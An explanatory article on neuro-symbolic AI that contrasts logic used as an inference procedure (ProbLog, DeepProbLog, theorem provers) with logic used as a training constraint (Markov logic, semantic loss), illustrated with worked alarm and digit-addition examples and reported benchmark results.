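# Directed and undirected neuro-symbolic integration: logic as an inference procedure and logic as a constraint

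## What does it mean to use logic as a procedure or as a constraint?

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks with knowledge that people have written down in logic. Neural networks learn from examples and handle raw data such as video and sensor readings well, but an engineer can't write a rule directly into an ordinary network. Logical rules can be written without examples. For instance, given the rule that an alarm goes off when there is a burglary or an earthquake, a program will always infer the alarm from either event. But the rule doesn't help the program recognise a burglar in a video. Researchers who combine the two approaches hope to train networks on less data and build systems whose conclusions people can check.

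In *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, De Smet and De Raedt (2025) list 26 neuro-symbolic systems in a table and complain of an "alphabet soup". Much of the variety comes from how a system uses its written knowledge. A directed system uses rules as steps of inference. For example, neural networks estimate whether there is a burglary or an earthquake, and the system applies a rule to those estimates to draw a conclusion about the alarm. In an undirected system, the networks estimate burglary, earthquake and alarm separately, and a formula acts as a constraint by measuring how consistent the three estimates are with one another.

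### Atoms, clauses, worlds and proofs

An atom is a basic statement that is true or false, such as burglary. Atoms can have arguments, as in smokes(mary), where smokes is a predicate (a property or relation) and mary is a constant that stands for one object.

Clauses join atoms into if-then statements. In *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021), a general clause has the form h₁ ∨ … ∨ hₖ ← b₁ ∧ … ∧ bₙ, where ← means "if", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Whenever all the conditions on the right hold, at least one of the conclusions on the left must hold. For example, burglary ∨ earthquake ← alarm means that if the alarm is sounding, there was a burglary or an earthquake, without specifying which. A definite clause, or rule, has exactly one conclusion, as in alarm ← burglary. A rule with no conditions is a fact. The programming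 language Prolog consists essentially of definite clauses. General clauses are more expressive, because a mechanical procedure can turn any set of formulas in first-order logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists") into them.

Rules often contain variables. The rule smokes(Y) ← smokes(X) ∧ influences(X, Y) covers every pair of people, and grounding it means replacing X and Y with every object they can stand for. With only John and Mary in the domain, this gives four ground rules, but the number grows fast. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve et al., 2025) counts the instances for a standard test problem, adding two handwritten digits from their images. One rule relates the first digit (10 options), the second digit (10 options) and the sum (19 options), so full grounding produces 1,900 instances. A search for only the instances relevant to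 one question needs far fewer, with one for the sum 0 and five for the sum 4.

A possible world is one assignment of true or false to every atom. Three atoms give eight possible worlds, and twenty atoms give more than a million. A model of a formula is a world in which the formula is true: the world with a burglary, no earthquake and a sounding alarm is a model of alarm ← burglary. (The word has nothing to do here with a machine-learning model.)

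A proof is a chain of rule applications that ends in the statement someone wants to establish. Given the fact burglary and the rule alarm ← burglary, the proof of alarm takes one step. If Mary calls when the alarm sounds and she hears it, a proof of calls(mary) needs both conditions. The alarm condition can be proved in two ways, through burglary or through earthquake. A program can look for proofs in two directions. Backward chaining starts from the query and searches for rules and facts that support it. Forward chaining starts from the facts and applies rules until nothing new follows; the textbook section *Bottom-Up Proof Procedure* in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* likens it to building a house on top of the structure already standing.

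The same line can have different models depending on whether one reads it as a formula or as part of a program. *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* (Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2013) gives the example a ← b. As a formula, it has three models, because it excludes only the world where b is true and a is false. As a program, it has one model, in which both atoms are false, because logic programming treats anything the program does not imply as false (the closed-world assumption). No rule makes b true, so b is false, and a is false because its only rule requires b.

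Under the closed-world assumption, the two rules alarm ← burglary and alarm ← earthquake together define the alarm, so it sounds if and only if there is a burglary or an earthquake. As an ordinary formula, the same content is alarm ↔ (burglary ∨ earthquake). In clause form, this formula consists of the two rules plus burglary ∨ earthquake ← alarm. This third clause has two conclusions, and no set of definite clauses can replace it. The closed-world assumption supplies it in the program, but in a constraint someone must add it explicitly.

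### Probabilities and truth degrees

Neural networks output numbers rather than true or false, so a neuro-symbolic system has to incorporate numbers into its logic. Researchers mostly do this in one of two ways, which are easy to confuse because both use numbers from 0 to 1.

In probabilistic logic, each atom is still true or false, and each possible world has a probability. The weighted model count of a formula is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. Suppose a burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake, independently, has probability 0.2. The formula "burglary or earthquake" is true in three worlds, where both happen (0.02), only the burglary happens (0.08), or only the earthquake happens (0.18), so its weighted model count is 0.28. Adding up worlds one by one soon becomes infeasible because each additional atom doubles their number, and the general problem is #P-complete,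 which makes it one of the hardest in the counting class #P. De Smet and De Raedt treat weighted model counting as a special case of neuro-symbolic inference, which they define as multiplying, for each world, the formula's value under the logic by the weight a network assigns to that world, and then summing the products.

Fuzzy logic changes the logic itself. Atoms now have truth degrees between 0 and 1, and "and", "or" and "not" become ordinary functions of those degrees. A t-norm is the function that plays the part of "and", and the other connectives follow from it. Three t-norms dominate the literature, and they agree with ordinary logic when every input is exactly 0 or 1. In between they differ a good deal:

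| T-norm | x and y | x or y | "and" of 0.5 and 0.5 | "or" of 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | x·y | x + y − x·y | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | min(1, x + y) | 0 | 1 |
| Gödel | min(x, y) | max(x, y) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

De Smet and De Raedt use the formula happy ⇒ (coffee ∨ publication) to compare fuzzy logic with probability. If happy has degree 1 and the other two atoms have degree 0.5, the formula is completely true under Łukasiewicz logic, because the degrees of coffee and publication add up to 1. If the same numbers are independent probabilities, the formula holds with probability 0.75, because there is neither coffee nor a publication in a quarter of cases. The product t-norm often gives the same answer as a probability calculation with independent atoms, but the answers differ once an atom occurs twice. For example, if burglary has the value 0.5, "burglary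 and not burglary" has degree 0.25 under the product t-norm but probability 0, because it is true in no possible world.

Fuzzy logic began as a theory of vague statements like "the room is warm". Most designers of neuro-symbolic systems regard a statement like "a burglary occurred" as either true or false, but they use fuzzy connectives because the functions are easy to compute and have derivatives, which training a network requires. Derkinderen and colleagues call much of this use "relatively naive" and point out that its link to the original true-or-false theory weakens, especially when inference takes several steps.

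### From Bayesian and Markov networks to logical languages

The terms "directed" and "undirected" come from the older field of probabilistic graphical models, where they name the two main types of model. Both types describe the joint probability of many variables with a graph that shows which variables depend on which.

A Bayesian network is a directed graph with no cycles. In the usual textbook example, arrows run from burglary and earthquake to alarm, and from alarm to each neighbour who might call. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the matching entry from each table gives the probability of a complete world, in which every variable has a value.

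A Markov network has undirected links. Each group of linked variables has a factor, which gives a non-negative score to every combination of their values. The probability of a world, meaning an assignment of values to all the variables, is the product of its scores divided by the sum of these products over all worlds. For example, a factor for two friends might score 10 when both smoke or neither does, and 1 when only one smokes. The four worlds then have scores 10, 10, 1 and 1, so the probability that both or neither smoke is 20/22, or about 0.91. The model does not specify that either friend's smoking causes the other's.

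Both types of network fix their variables in advance, so a network built for one town does not fit another town with different people. Statistical relational AI, which joins logic to graphical models, uses clauses with logical variables as templates. Grounding the clauses for a particular set of people produces a network of the right size, in which all instances of a clause share the same parameter. The field developed two families of languages, one for each type of network.

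The best-known directed language is ProbLog, a probabilistic version of Prolog that De Raedt, Kimmig and Toivonen introduced in 2007. A ProbLog program now usually consists of facts with probabilities and ordinary rules. Choosing each fact in or out at random yields a plain logic program with exactly one intended model, so every choice of facts leads to one world. The probability of a query is the probability that it is true in a random choice. Fierens and colleagues work through an alarm example in which burglary has probability 0.1, earthquake has probability 0.2, and John has a 0.7 chance of hearing the alarm and therefore calling. The alarm goes off with probability 0.28, so John calls with probability 0.28 × 0.7 = 0.196. One can also reason from the call back to its cause. Given that John has called, the probability of a burglary rises from 0.1 to 0.07/0.196, or about 0.36. A directed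 language thus fixes how causes or conditions produce the rest of a world, but it doesn't limit which questions one can ask about that world, and evidence about a conclusion does change the probability of its conditions.

Markov logic is undirected. In *Markov logic networks*, Richardson and Domingos (2006) observe that a set of logical formulas acts as hard constraints, because a world that violates even one of them is impossible. They soften these constraints by giving each formula a weight, so that violating a formula makes a world less probable but not impossible. The larger the weight, the less probable the world becomes. Their examples include "smoking causes cancer" and "friends of friends are friends", which aren't true of everybody but still carry information as tendencies. With hard constraints, one would have to discard these formulas or derive nonsense from them. Formulas in Markov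 logic can take any form that first-order logic allows, and no atom in them is designated as the conclusion.

### The distinction and its names

*From Statistical Relational to Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (De Raedt, Dumančić et al., 2020) extended this division to systems with neural networks. The survey compares statistical relational and neuro-symbolic AI along seven dimensions, the first of which is directed versus undirected. It distinguishes the two types by the form of their clauses. In a definite clause, the arrow shows what one can infer from what, much as an arrow does in a Bayesian network. In a general clause, the same conditions may lead to several conclusions, and establishing the conditions does not determine which one to draw. General clauses are therefore poorly suited to inference steps but work well as restrictions on which combinations of atoms may occur together.

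De Raedt and colleagues also tie the choice to what the user knows. A directed rule suits someone who knows that certain variables have a direct "causal" influence on another, while a constraint requires knowing only that the variables are related. They are right to put "causal" in quotation marks, because alarm ← burglary and burglary ← alarm are both definite clauses, and nothing in the logic requires the arrow to follow the direction of causation.

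The survey classifies DeepProbLog and Neural Theorem Provers as directed because both chain backward from a query. DeepProbLog adds neural networks to ProbLog, and Neural Theorem Provers make Prolog-style proof search differentiable. The survey also classifies ∂ILP as directed, though it compiles definite clauses forward into a network. It classifies Semantic Loss, Semantic-Based Regularization and Relational Neural Machines as undirected. The first two turn formulas into a logical penalty, a term in the training loss that grows as the network's outputs violate a formula. Relational Neural Machines are a neural extension of Markov logic.

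The names have changed since. *From statistical relational to neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the survey, made the approach to inference the first dimension and distinguished proof-based from model-based systems. In the underlying proof-theoretic view, reasoning means finding a proof of a query, while in the model-theoretic view it means finding a world that satisfies every formula. The article also draws a practical consequence that was less explicit in 2020. Proof-based systems use proofs to build the network's architecture, because a proof has the shape of a computation, with facts at the bottom and the query at the top. Model-based systems put the logic in the loss function, because a constraint describes desired behaviour and the loss function is the standard tool for getting a network to behave as desired.

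Derkinderen and colleagues (2025) prefer the plainer terms "constraints" and "rules", and call the choice between them one of the field's most fundamental divisions. They treat rules as definitions of one predicate in terms of others. The three pairs of names overlap heavily but do not classify every system the same way, and the 2021 version of the survey by Marra and colleagues lists DeepProbLog in its table as both proof-based and model-based.

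All three accounts associate constraints with soft pressure during training, which is common but not necessary. A workshop paper by Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, distinguishes encouraging compliance from enforcing it. A penalty in the loss permits trade-offs and does not guarantee compliance on future inputs, whereas an explicit layer after the network can check outputs and repair or reject those that violate a formula. A constraint can therefore be as strict as a rule. It is a constraint because it relates atoms without a fixed order of inference.

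### The alarm, worked both ways

Derkinderen and colleagues write the alarm example both with logic as a procedure and with logic as a constraint. Numbers make the difference easy to see. Suppose one network processes a video and assigns a probability of 0.6 to a burglary, another processes seismic sensor data and assigns a probability of 0.3 to an earthquake, and the two events are independent.

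In the directed version, the rules alarm ← burglary and alarm ← earthquake define the alarm, so it has no network of its own. The alarm stays silent only if neither cause occurs, which has probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the alarm has probability 0.72. The outputs of the two networks fully determine this value, so the three probabilities always agree with the rules.

In the undirected version a third network looks at the video and the sensor data and predicts the alarm directly. Say that it outputs 0.2. The formula alarm ↔ (burglary ∨ earthquake) now ties three separate predictions together, and its weighted model count shows how well they fit. If the three outputs count as independent probabilities, the eight possible worlds look like this:

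| Alarm | Burglary | Earthquake | Probability | Formula true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.036 | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 0.084 | yes |
| yes | no | yes | 0.024 | yes |
| yes | no | no | 0.056 | no |
| no | yes | yes | 0.144 | no |
| no | yes | no | 0.336 | no |
| no | no | yes | 0.096 | no |
| no | no | no | 0.224 | yes |

The probabilities of the four worlds that satisfy the formula add up to 0.368. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) defines a penalty, the semantic loss, which is, up to a constant factor, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula holds when each atom is drawn independently from the network's outputs. Here the penalty is −ln 0.368 = 1.00. It would be 0 if the outputs satisfied the formula with certainty. Most of the remaining probability falls on one row of the table, the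 world with a burglary, no earthquake and no alarm.

Training lowers the penalty by following its gradient, the rate at which the penalty changes as each output changes. Write a, b and e for the three outputs and q = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − e) for the probability of at least one cause. The formula then holds with probability

S = a·q + (1 − a)(1 − q),

and the penalty is −ln S. Its rates of change are

- for the alarm, −(2q − 1)/S = −0.44/0.368 ≈ −1.20;
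- for burglary, (1 − 2a)(1 − e)/S = 0.42/0.368 ≈ +1.14;
- for earthquake, (1 − 2a)(1 − b)/S = 0.24/0.368 ≈ +0.65.

Gradient descent moves each output against the sign of its rate, so the alarm output rises and the burglary and earthquake outputs fall. If we could adjust the outputs directly, a step of size 0.1 would take alarm from 0.20 to about 0.32, burglary from 0.60 to 0.49 and earthquake from 0.30 to 0.23, and the penalty would fall from 1.00 to 0.77. In a real system the step changes the networks' weights, so the outputs don't move by exactly these amounts, but the penalty still pushes each one in the same direction.

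Influence therefore runs in both directions. The high estimate for burglary pushes the alarm estimate up, and the low estimate for the alarm pushes the burglary estimate down. The sign of each push depends on the current outputs, through the terms 2q − 1 and 1 − 2a. If the alarm network had predicted 0.9, the same formula would have pushed the burglary and earthquake estimates up, and if it had predicted 0.5, the formula would not have changed them.

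The directed version can also pass a learning signal from the conclusion back to its conditions, but only when a training label is supplied. If the label records that the alarm sounded, the loss is −ln 0.72 = 0.33, and its gradient pushes the probabilities of burglary and earthquake up, burglary more strongly. A label recording silence would push both down. Without a label, the definition computes 0.72 and there is nothing to learn from. The constraint produces a gradient on every example, labelled or not, because the alarm network's own prediction takes the place of the label. Xu and colleagues use this to train on unlabelled images.

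That guess can be wrong, because the penalty is low whenever the three predictions are consistent with each other, even if all of them are mistaken. If there was a burglary but the alarm network is undertrained, the constraint still lowers the correct estimate for burglary. Labels elsewhere in the training data have to outweigh this effect, so designers normally add the penalty to an ordinary supervised loss instead of using it alone. The definition avoids this conflict because it involves no separate prediction about the alarm. But this also means that a recording of the siren, the most direct evidence, cannot affect the calculation unless someone writes further rules for it.

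Both calculations assumed independence, a popular assumption because it keeps the arithmetic short, but one that affects the result. If every earthquake came with a burglary, the definition would give the alarm a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.72. If the two never coincided, it would give 0.9. In a 2026 workshop paper, Marra and colleagues treat the belief that symbols must be independent as a common misconception and list several systems that model how symbols depend on one another.

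Fuzzy logic would also change the numbers in both versions. For truth degrees of 0.6 and 0.3, the Łukasiewicz "or" gives the alarm a truth degree of 0.9, the Gödel "or" gives 0.6, and the product "or" gives 0.72. The choice between rule and constraint is therefore separate from the choice between probabilities and truth degrees, and systems exist for all four combinations.

The two versions also respond differently when the knowledge changes. Suppose the building's owner connects a smoke detector to the same alarm, and a third network estimates the probability of fire at 0.5. In the directed version, an engineer adds the rule alarm ← fire, and the alarm's probability rises at once to 1 − 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.86. In the undirected version with a training penalty, the formula affects the alarm network's predictions only through the weights learned in training, so editing it has no effect until the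 network is retrained.

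## How does a system reason backward from a question to a neural network?

In the alarm example, it was easy to see which network outputs the answer depended on. With many rules and objects, a program has to find them by backward chaining, which follows the rules from the question down to atoms that a network can evaluate. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) builds a system of this kind by adding one construct, the neural predicate, to ProbLog, the probabilistic version of Prolog. A neural predicate is an atom whose probability is the output of a neural network. This lets a network compute the probability of a fact from an image, whereas in ProbLog someone writes that probability into the program.

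### From a question to a probability

The standard test is again digit addition, with images from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. Each training example consists of two images and their sum, without labels for the individual digits. This is distant supervision, because only the conclusion, the sum, has a label.

The program needs two lines. One of them declares digit to be a neural predicate and names the network behind it, m_digit. For any image, this line stands for ten atoms, from digit(image, 0) to digit(image, 9), of which exactly one is true. The network m_digit ends in a softmax, a function that turns ten raw scores into ten positive numbers with a total of 1, and these numbers serve as the probabilities of the ten atoms. The other line is an ordinary rule:

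addition(A, B, Sum) ← digit(A, M) ∧ digit(B, N) ∧ Sum = M + N.

The rule contains all the arithmetic, so the network only has to recognise digits.

Suppose the query is addition(image1, image2, 1), meaning "the two digits add up to 1". DeepProbLog looks for a rule whose conclusion matches the query and finds the addition rule. It substitutes the two images for A and B, and 1 for Sum, then tries to prove the rule's conditions. Only two pairs of digits satisfy them, 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, so there are two proofs. Neither proof uses the other 98 pairs or any atom about the digits 2 to 9.

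The network now processes both images. Say that it gives image 1 a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and gives image 2 a probability of 0.3 of being a 0 and 0.6 of being a 1. DeepProbLog collects the two proofs in a formula:

addition(image1, image2, 1) ↔ (digit(image1, 0) ∧ digit(image2, 1)) ∨ (digit(image1, 1) ∧ digit(image2, 0)).

The probability of the query is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.48 + 0.03 = 0.51.

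Adding the probabilities of the two proofs is correct here because an image shows only one digit, so the proofs can't both hold. In most programs, more than one proof can hold at once. Manhaeve and colleagues use a version of the alarm program in which burglary has probability 0.1, earthquake has probability 0.2, and Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5. There are two proofs that Mary calls, one through burglary (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05) and one through earthquake (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10). Their sum is 0.15, but the correct probability is 0.14 because the sum counts the worlds with both events twice.

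DeepProbLog therefore compiles the formula into a circuit before evaluating it. For Mary's call, an equivalent formula is

hears_alarm(mary) ∧ (burglary ∨ (¬burglary ∧ earthquake)),

where ¬ means "not". The two sides of the "or" now exclude each other, so their probabilities can be added, and the parts of each "and" have no atoms in common, so theirs can be multiplied. The result is 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.14. Compilation is the expensive step, because it has to solve the hard counting problem behind every weighted model count. But a circuit depends only on the program and the query, not on the images or the network's weights, so the system can keep it and insert new probabilities each time. For digit addition, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, needed just 19 circuits for the whole training set, one for each sum from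 0 to 18.

### How a label on the sum trains the digit classifier

Suppose the label on the pair of images is indeed 1. The loss is −ln 0.51 = 0.67, and training needs to know how it changes with each network output. The circuit can compute this along with the probability. Each node holds a value together with the derivatives of that value. An "or" node adds the values and the derivatives of its inputs, and an "and" node applies the product rule from calculus. For the outputs on image 1, the nodes are:

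| Node | Value | Derivative for P(0) | Derivative for P(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 is 0 and image 2 is 1 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Image 1 is 1 and image 2 is 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Either proof | 0.51 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Dividing the last row by −0.51 gives the derivatives of the loss, which are −1.18 for P(0) and −0.59 for P(1). The other eight digits have derivative 0. An increase in either P(0) or P(1) would lower the loss, but the ten probabilities must add up to 1, so the softmax makes them compete. Carrying the gradient through the softmax by the chain rule gives a simple expression for the raw score of each digit k:

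∂loss/∂score(k) = p(k) − r(k).

Here p(k) is the network's current probability for digit k, and r(k) is the probability of digit k given that the sum is 1. For image 1, r(0) = 0.48/0.51 = 0.94 and r(1) = 0.03/0.51 = 0.06. The derivative is therefore 0.80 − 0.94 = −0.14 for the score of 0 and 0.10 − 0.06 = +0.04 for the score of 1. For the digits 2 to 9, r(k) is zero, so their derivatives are positive and total 0.10. Gradient descent raises the score of 0 and lowers the other nine, and ordinary backpropagation then updates the network's weights.

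If someone had labelled image 1 as a 0, the gradient would have the same form, with r(0) = 1 and every other r(k) = 0. The rule thus converts a label on the sum into a graded label on each image, which for image 1 is "94% a zero, 6% a one". For image 2, the graded label is 94% a one. Because the network gave that digit a probability of only 0.60, the derivative for its score is larger in magnitude, at 0.60 − 0.94 = −0.34.

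Graded labels depend on what the network already predicts, but an untrained network can still start learning because some sums determine both digits. If the network gives every digit the same probability, a sum of 1 favours 0 and 1 equally for each image. But a sum of 0 is possible only with two zeros, and a sum of 18 only with two nines, so these examples label both images exactly. Once the network recognises zeros, it can learn ones from pairs that contain a zero and sum to 1, and then the remaining digits in the same way.

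The same gradients can also train probabilities in the program. Manhaeve and colleagues describe a game in which a player tosses two coins, draws a ball, and wins if the ball is red or at least one coin shows heads. A network gives the coins probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 of showing heads, and the program starts with a probability of 0.5 for a red ball. The player loses only if both coins show tails and the ball is not red, so the probability of winning is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.96. Its derivatives with respect to the three probabilities are 0.4 for the first coin, 0.05 for the second, and 0.08 for the ball. Training on a win therefore mostly raises the probability that the first coin shows heads, which was already the most likely explanation.

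This kind of training worked well for digit addition, especially with little data. Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a convolutional network (a standard image classifier) that predicted the sum directly:

| Training pairs | Convolutional network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

When trained on 300 pairs, DeepProbLog's accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Its advantage over the convolutional network makes sense, because the convolutional network has to learn 100 combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog's network only has to tell ten digits apart. Keeping the arithmetic out of the network also makes the network reusable. When the researchers changed the program to add two-digit numbers, the classifier trained on single-digit sums got 93.4% of the new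 sums right without further training, compared with 95.2% after training on two-digit sums.

A DeepProbLog program can also describe faults in the data. In one experiment, 80% of the labels were replaced with random numbers. The convolutional network's accuracy fell to 8.8% and plain DeepProbLog's to 46.4%. With an added rule that a label is random with some unknown probability, DeepProbLog reached 73.2% and estimated that probability at 0.803.

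Training fails when the labels don't constrain the network enough. In another experiment, a third image replaced the number that gave the sum, and the network soon classified every image as 0. The loss did not penalize this, because 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. This is a reasoning shortcut, a solution that fits the labels and the logic but gives the atoms unintended meanings. Manhaeve and colleagues avoided it by adding a term to the loss that rewards variety in the network's predictions. With a weight of 8 on this term, the network learned the right digits in every run, but with a weight of 2, training still ended in the all-zero solution.

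### Matching symbols by similarity

DeepProbLog uses neural networks only at the ends of a proof. The earlier steps match symbols exactly, so a query about grandpaOf fails if the program only has a rule for grandfatherOf. A year earlier, Rocktäschel and Riedel had made the matching itself trainable in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2017). Their Neural Theorem Provers fill gaps in knowledge bases, which are large collections of facts such as "France borders Belgium". Each predicate and constant has a vector of numbers that training adjusts. Two symbols match with a score of e^(−d), where d is the distance between their vectors, so identical symbols score 1 and symbols far apart score close to 0. Variables work as they do in Prolog.

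The search otherwise follows Prolog's backward chaining. It matches the query against every fact and rule, then tries to prove each rule's conditions in the same way, down to a fixed depth. A proof's score is the minimum of its match scores, and the query's score is the maximum of its proof scores. This minimum and maximum are the Gödel "and" and "or" of fuzzy logic.

Suppose the query is grandpaOf(abe, bart), the facts are fatherOf(abe, homer) and parentOf(homer, bart), and the rule is grandfatherOf(X, Y) ← fatherOf(X, Z) ∧ parentOf(Z, Y). If grandpaOf matches grandfatherOf with a score of 0.7, the rule gives a proof with score 0.7, because both conditions match facts exactly. The prover can also match the query directly with fatherOf(abe, homer). If grandpaOf matches fatherOf with a score of 0.4 and bart matches homer with 0.3, this second proof has score 0.3, so the prover chooses the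 first.

However, the vectors start at random, so grandpaOf and grandfatherOf might initially match with a score of only 0.2. The bad proof then scores highest, and its weakest match is between bart and homer. If the query is a true fact, training raises its score by moving Bart's vector toward Homer's, while the match between grandpaOf and grandfatherOf, which should improve, gets no gradient.

In a realistic knowledge base this problem is much worse, because any symbol matches any other to some degree and hardly any proof fails outright. Rocktäschel and Riedel give the example of a rule with two conditions and a knowledge base of 1,000 facts. Each condition can match any fact, so the rule produces 1,000,000 proof scores, but only one of these proofs receives gradients. They kept only the best few matches for the first condition to save computation. They also trained the prover jointly with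 ComplEx, a method that scores facts directly from the vectors without rules, to get better vectors.

The prover alone did not do particularly well against ComplEx. On the Countries test, which asks for the continent of a country, its area under the precision-recall curve (100 is perfect) was 90.8, 87.4 and 56.7 on three tasks of increasing difficulty, compared with 99.4, 88.0 and 48.4 for ComplEx. The jointly trained version outperformed ComplEx on three of four knowledge bases. It also learned rules that people could read. The researchers supplied rule templates with blank predicates, training found a vector for each blank, and the known predicate with the nearest vector filled it. One learned rule was locatedIn(X, Y) ← neighborOf(X, Z) ∧ locatedIn(Z, Y), a sensible rule of thumb for continents.

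Minervini, Riedel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, reduced the number of proofs with Conditional Theorem Provers. In these, a trainable function takes the goal and produces a small set of rules for proving it, so the system doesn't try every rule on every goal. This did not change what a score means.

Maene and De Raedt argued in *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic* (2023) that the problem lay in the scores. They showed that a Neural Theorem Prover can score the same query differently in two programs with the same logical content. One program has the rule eq(X, X) ← p(X) and the facts p(a), p(b) and p(c). The other has the same three facts but replaces the rule with eq(a, a), eq(b, b) and eq(c, c). Suppose a and b match with a score of 0.25, while c lies halfway between them and matches each with 0.5. The query eq(a,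 b) scores 0.25 in the first program. It scores 0.5 in the second, because it can match eq(c, c) and only the weakest match counts.

DeepSoftLog treats each soft match as a probabilistic ProbLog fact. If landslide and earthquake match with a score of 0.5, the program contains the fact "landslide ≃ earthquake" with probability 0.5, where ≃ stands for a soft match. In each possible world the two symbols either match or don't, and the rest is ordinary ProbLog inference. Programmers also mark which symbols may match softly, which limits the number of proofs.

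In the family example with the unlucky starting values, the good proof has probability 0.2 and the bad one 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. From these two proofs alone, the query has probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.296. Its derivative is 0.88 with respect to the match between grandpaOf and grandfatherOf, 0.32 for bart and homer, and 0.24 for grandpaOf and fatherOf. Every match gets a gradient during training, and the one that should improve gets the largest.

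On the two harder Countries tasks, DeepSoftLog scored 97.7 and 97.9, compared with 91.8 and 94.8 for Conditional Theorem Provers. When Maene and De Raedt put the Gödel functions back into their own system, its score on the middle task fell from 97.7 to 23.7. This drop supports their diagnosis but probably overstates how much the functions hurt performance, since the original Neural Theorem Prover scored 87.4 on the same task with them. DeepSoftLog also needs exact probabilistic inference, which takes a lot of computation. Keeping only the few best proofs is a common way to reduce the computation, but it brings the sparse gradients back.

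### Putting probabilities on the steps of a proof

DeepProbLog and DeepSoftLog both assign probabilities to possible worlds, so they need compilation when proofs overlap. *DeepStochLog* (Winters, Marra and colleagues, 2021) avoids overlaps by starting from stochastic logic programs, in which a rule's probability is the chance that a prover uses it. The probabilities of all rules for the same predicate add up to 1, and a proof's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Two different proofs are different possible runs of the same random process, so they can't both happen, and the system can compute a query's probability by adding the probabilities of its proofs.

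This also changes the answer from the probability that the query is true to the probability of completing a proof. In the earlier alarm example, burglary had probability 0.6 and earthquake 0.3, so the alarm had probability 0.72. A stochastic prover that picks the burglary rule half of the time and the earthquake rule the other half completes a proof with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. For digit addition, both probabilities are 0.51 because there is only one addition rule and each image has only one digit.

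Winters and colleagues wrote their programs as grammars, with rules that build up a sequence of symbols or images. A neural grammar rule gets its probabilities from a network, much as a neural predicate does. The system also stores the result of each intermediate goal so that it can reuse it in other proofs. On single-digit addition it reached 97.9% accuracy, similar to DeepProbLog's 97.2%. With four-digit numbers it reached 92.7%, while DeepProbLog exceeded the one-hour limit. Some runs end in failure, however, so the probabilities of all possible answers can add up to less than 1. Correcting for this takes a lot of computation, and Winters and colleagues left it out because often only the ranking of proofs matters.

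DeepStochLog's networks take only part of the goal as input, such as a single image, and choose from a fixed list of outputs. *DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025) removes both restrictions. At each step, a network compares the vector of the entire current goal with the vector of every goal that could come next, and a softmax turns the comparisons into probabilities. Suppose the goal is to prove that Turkey is in Asia, using the rule that neighbouring countries lie in the same region. The prover has to choose between the two neighbours in the knowledge base, Iraq and Greece. Fixed rule probabilities would favour the same neighbour whether the question is about Asia or Europe, but a network that takes in the whole goal can learn to choose Iraq for Asia and Greece for Europe.

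Jiao and colleagues then showed that such a prover is a Markov decision process, the standard model of making decisions in sequence. The state is the current goal, and an action is the choice of a rule or fact. The reward is +1 for proving a true query, −1 for proving a false one, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is therefore the probability of proving the query if it is true, and minus that probability if it is false. Maximising reward trains the prover to succeed on true queries and fail on false ones. An additional action lets the prover give up, since it would otherwise have no choice when only one rule applies.

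The benefit of this view is that methods for solving decision processes become available for proofs. If there are few enough distinct goals, dynamic programming computes the success probability exactly by solving each goal once. Otherwise, reinforcement learning can train the network on a sample of proofs. Jiao and colleagues tried both on the addition of long numbers, again with labels only for the sum. The table gives the percentage of sums that each system got entirely right:

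| Digits per number | DeepStochLog | DeepSoftLog | DeepProofLog, exact | DeepProofLog, sampled | Classifier that reads 99.07% of digits correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92.7 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 93.5 | 92.9 |
| 15 | timed out | 77.1 | 80.8 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| 100 | timed out | timed out | 37.8 | 0.0 | 15.4 |

The time limit was 24 hours. For 15-digit numbers, exact DeepProofLog trained in 42 minutes and DeepSoftLog in 1,325 minutes. Accuracy on 100-digit numbers is low, at 37.8%, because a single misread digit among 200 makes the sum wrong. If errors are independent, this corresponds to reading about 99.5% of the digits correctly. The exact version also completed training on 500-digit numbers and got 6.0% of the sums right, but that figure is very uncertain because MNIST's 10,000 test images are only enough for ten sums of that length.

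Two details weaken the comparison. DeepSoftLog's "timed out" at 100 digits reflects the time limit used here, as Maene and De Raedt had reported 25.6% for the same length. Much of the speed also comes from how the researchers wrote the program. It adds the numbers column by column and passes only the carry to the next column, so the work grows in proportion to the length. DeepSoftLog's program used a similar method. Without such a shortcut, sampling had to search an enormous number of digit combinations, and it failed completely at 100 digits.

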